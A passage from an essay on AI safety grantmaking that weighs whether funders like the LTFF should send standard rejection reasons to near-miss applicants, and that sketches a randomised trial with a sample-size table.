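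Suppose our deception researcher gets a letter saying the main doubt was her access to models. She spends two months arranging access and applies to another funder, whose grantmaker had assumed she would have it but thinks too many people already study deception. The letter was accurate about the first decision but of little help in predicting the second. If it had been vaguer, she might have asked a few other people before spending two months on access.

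This problem may be smaller in AI safety than at the NIH. Some former LTFF managers now assess applications at the ARM Fund, so the reason for an earlier rejection may still apply there. That is less likely at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where the evaluators change. Checkable reasons, such as a missing budget or an ineligible legal structure, should be more likely to remain valid than opinions about whether a research direction is promising.

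A funder could tell applicants how many evaluators shared a doubt, or mention only doubts that two evaluators raised independently. An applicant who was narrowly rejected may benefit most from hearing that another funder could easily disagree. Knowing this would also make her less likely to overreact to one person's comment.

### A trial that a fund could run

A fund could test standard reasons on its own applicants. Most near misses get no reasons now, so a trial wouldn't take anything away from them. It could work like this:

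1. Once a decision is final, the lead grantmaker ticks the standard reasons for every near miss, including those who won't receive them.
2. A second grantmaker does the same without seeing the first one's choices or notes.
3. Software randomly picks half of the applicants to receive the reasons. The letters are otherwise identical, and all of them say that the application was a near miss, so that the trial doesn't confuse the effect of reasons with the effect of encouragement.
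4. Eighteen months later, the fund checks who has reapplied, who has received money from any funder, and who still works on AI safety.

Reapplication is the easiest outcome to measure, but it could mislead on its own. If reasons persuade ten people to drop weak plans and ten others to improve good ones and reapply, the reapplication rate might not change. So the fund should also have the new proposals scored by people who don't know which letter each applicant received. It should also record how much time staff spend on replies and complaints. Public grant databases would be more dependable than a survey for finding out who got money elsewhere, because few rejected contacts answered GiveWell.

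The main difficulty is the number of applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The LTFF rejected roughly 240 applications a year after a real evaluation. The table uses two guesses, that a quarter of these were near misses and that 30% of rejected applicants reapply if they aren't given reasons.

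| Reapplication rate with reasons | People needed in total | Time with 60 near misses a year | Time with all 240 rejections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 180 | 3 years | 9 months |
| 40% | About 710 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 35% | About 2,750 | 46 years | 11 years |

A tick-box letter probably wouldn't raise reapplications from 30% to 50%, so a fund of the LTFF's size couldn't learn much from a trial of near misses alone. Several funders could run the same trial and pool their results, though they would have to agree on what counts as a near miss. Coefficient Giving could instead randomise replies to expressions of interest, which it receives in much larger numbers, but this would test a different group, many of whom are far below the bar.

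MATS might be the easiest place to start testing whether feedback helps. It turns down around 2,000 people per cohort and already scores many of them on research, technical and soft skills. With 1,000 people in each group, a trial could detect a rise in reapplications from 30% to 36%. The results might not apply to grant applicants, however, because they may need to know what is wrong with a particular plan, while fellowship applicants mostly need to know whether to build their skills.

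The second grantmaker's ticks would be useful much sooner. After a year, with 60 near misses, a fund could estimate to within about 13 percentage points how often two grantmakers choose the same main reason. If they agreed only a third of the time, the fund would have good grounds not to send one grantmaker's reason as if it were the fund's.
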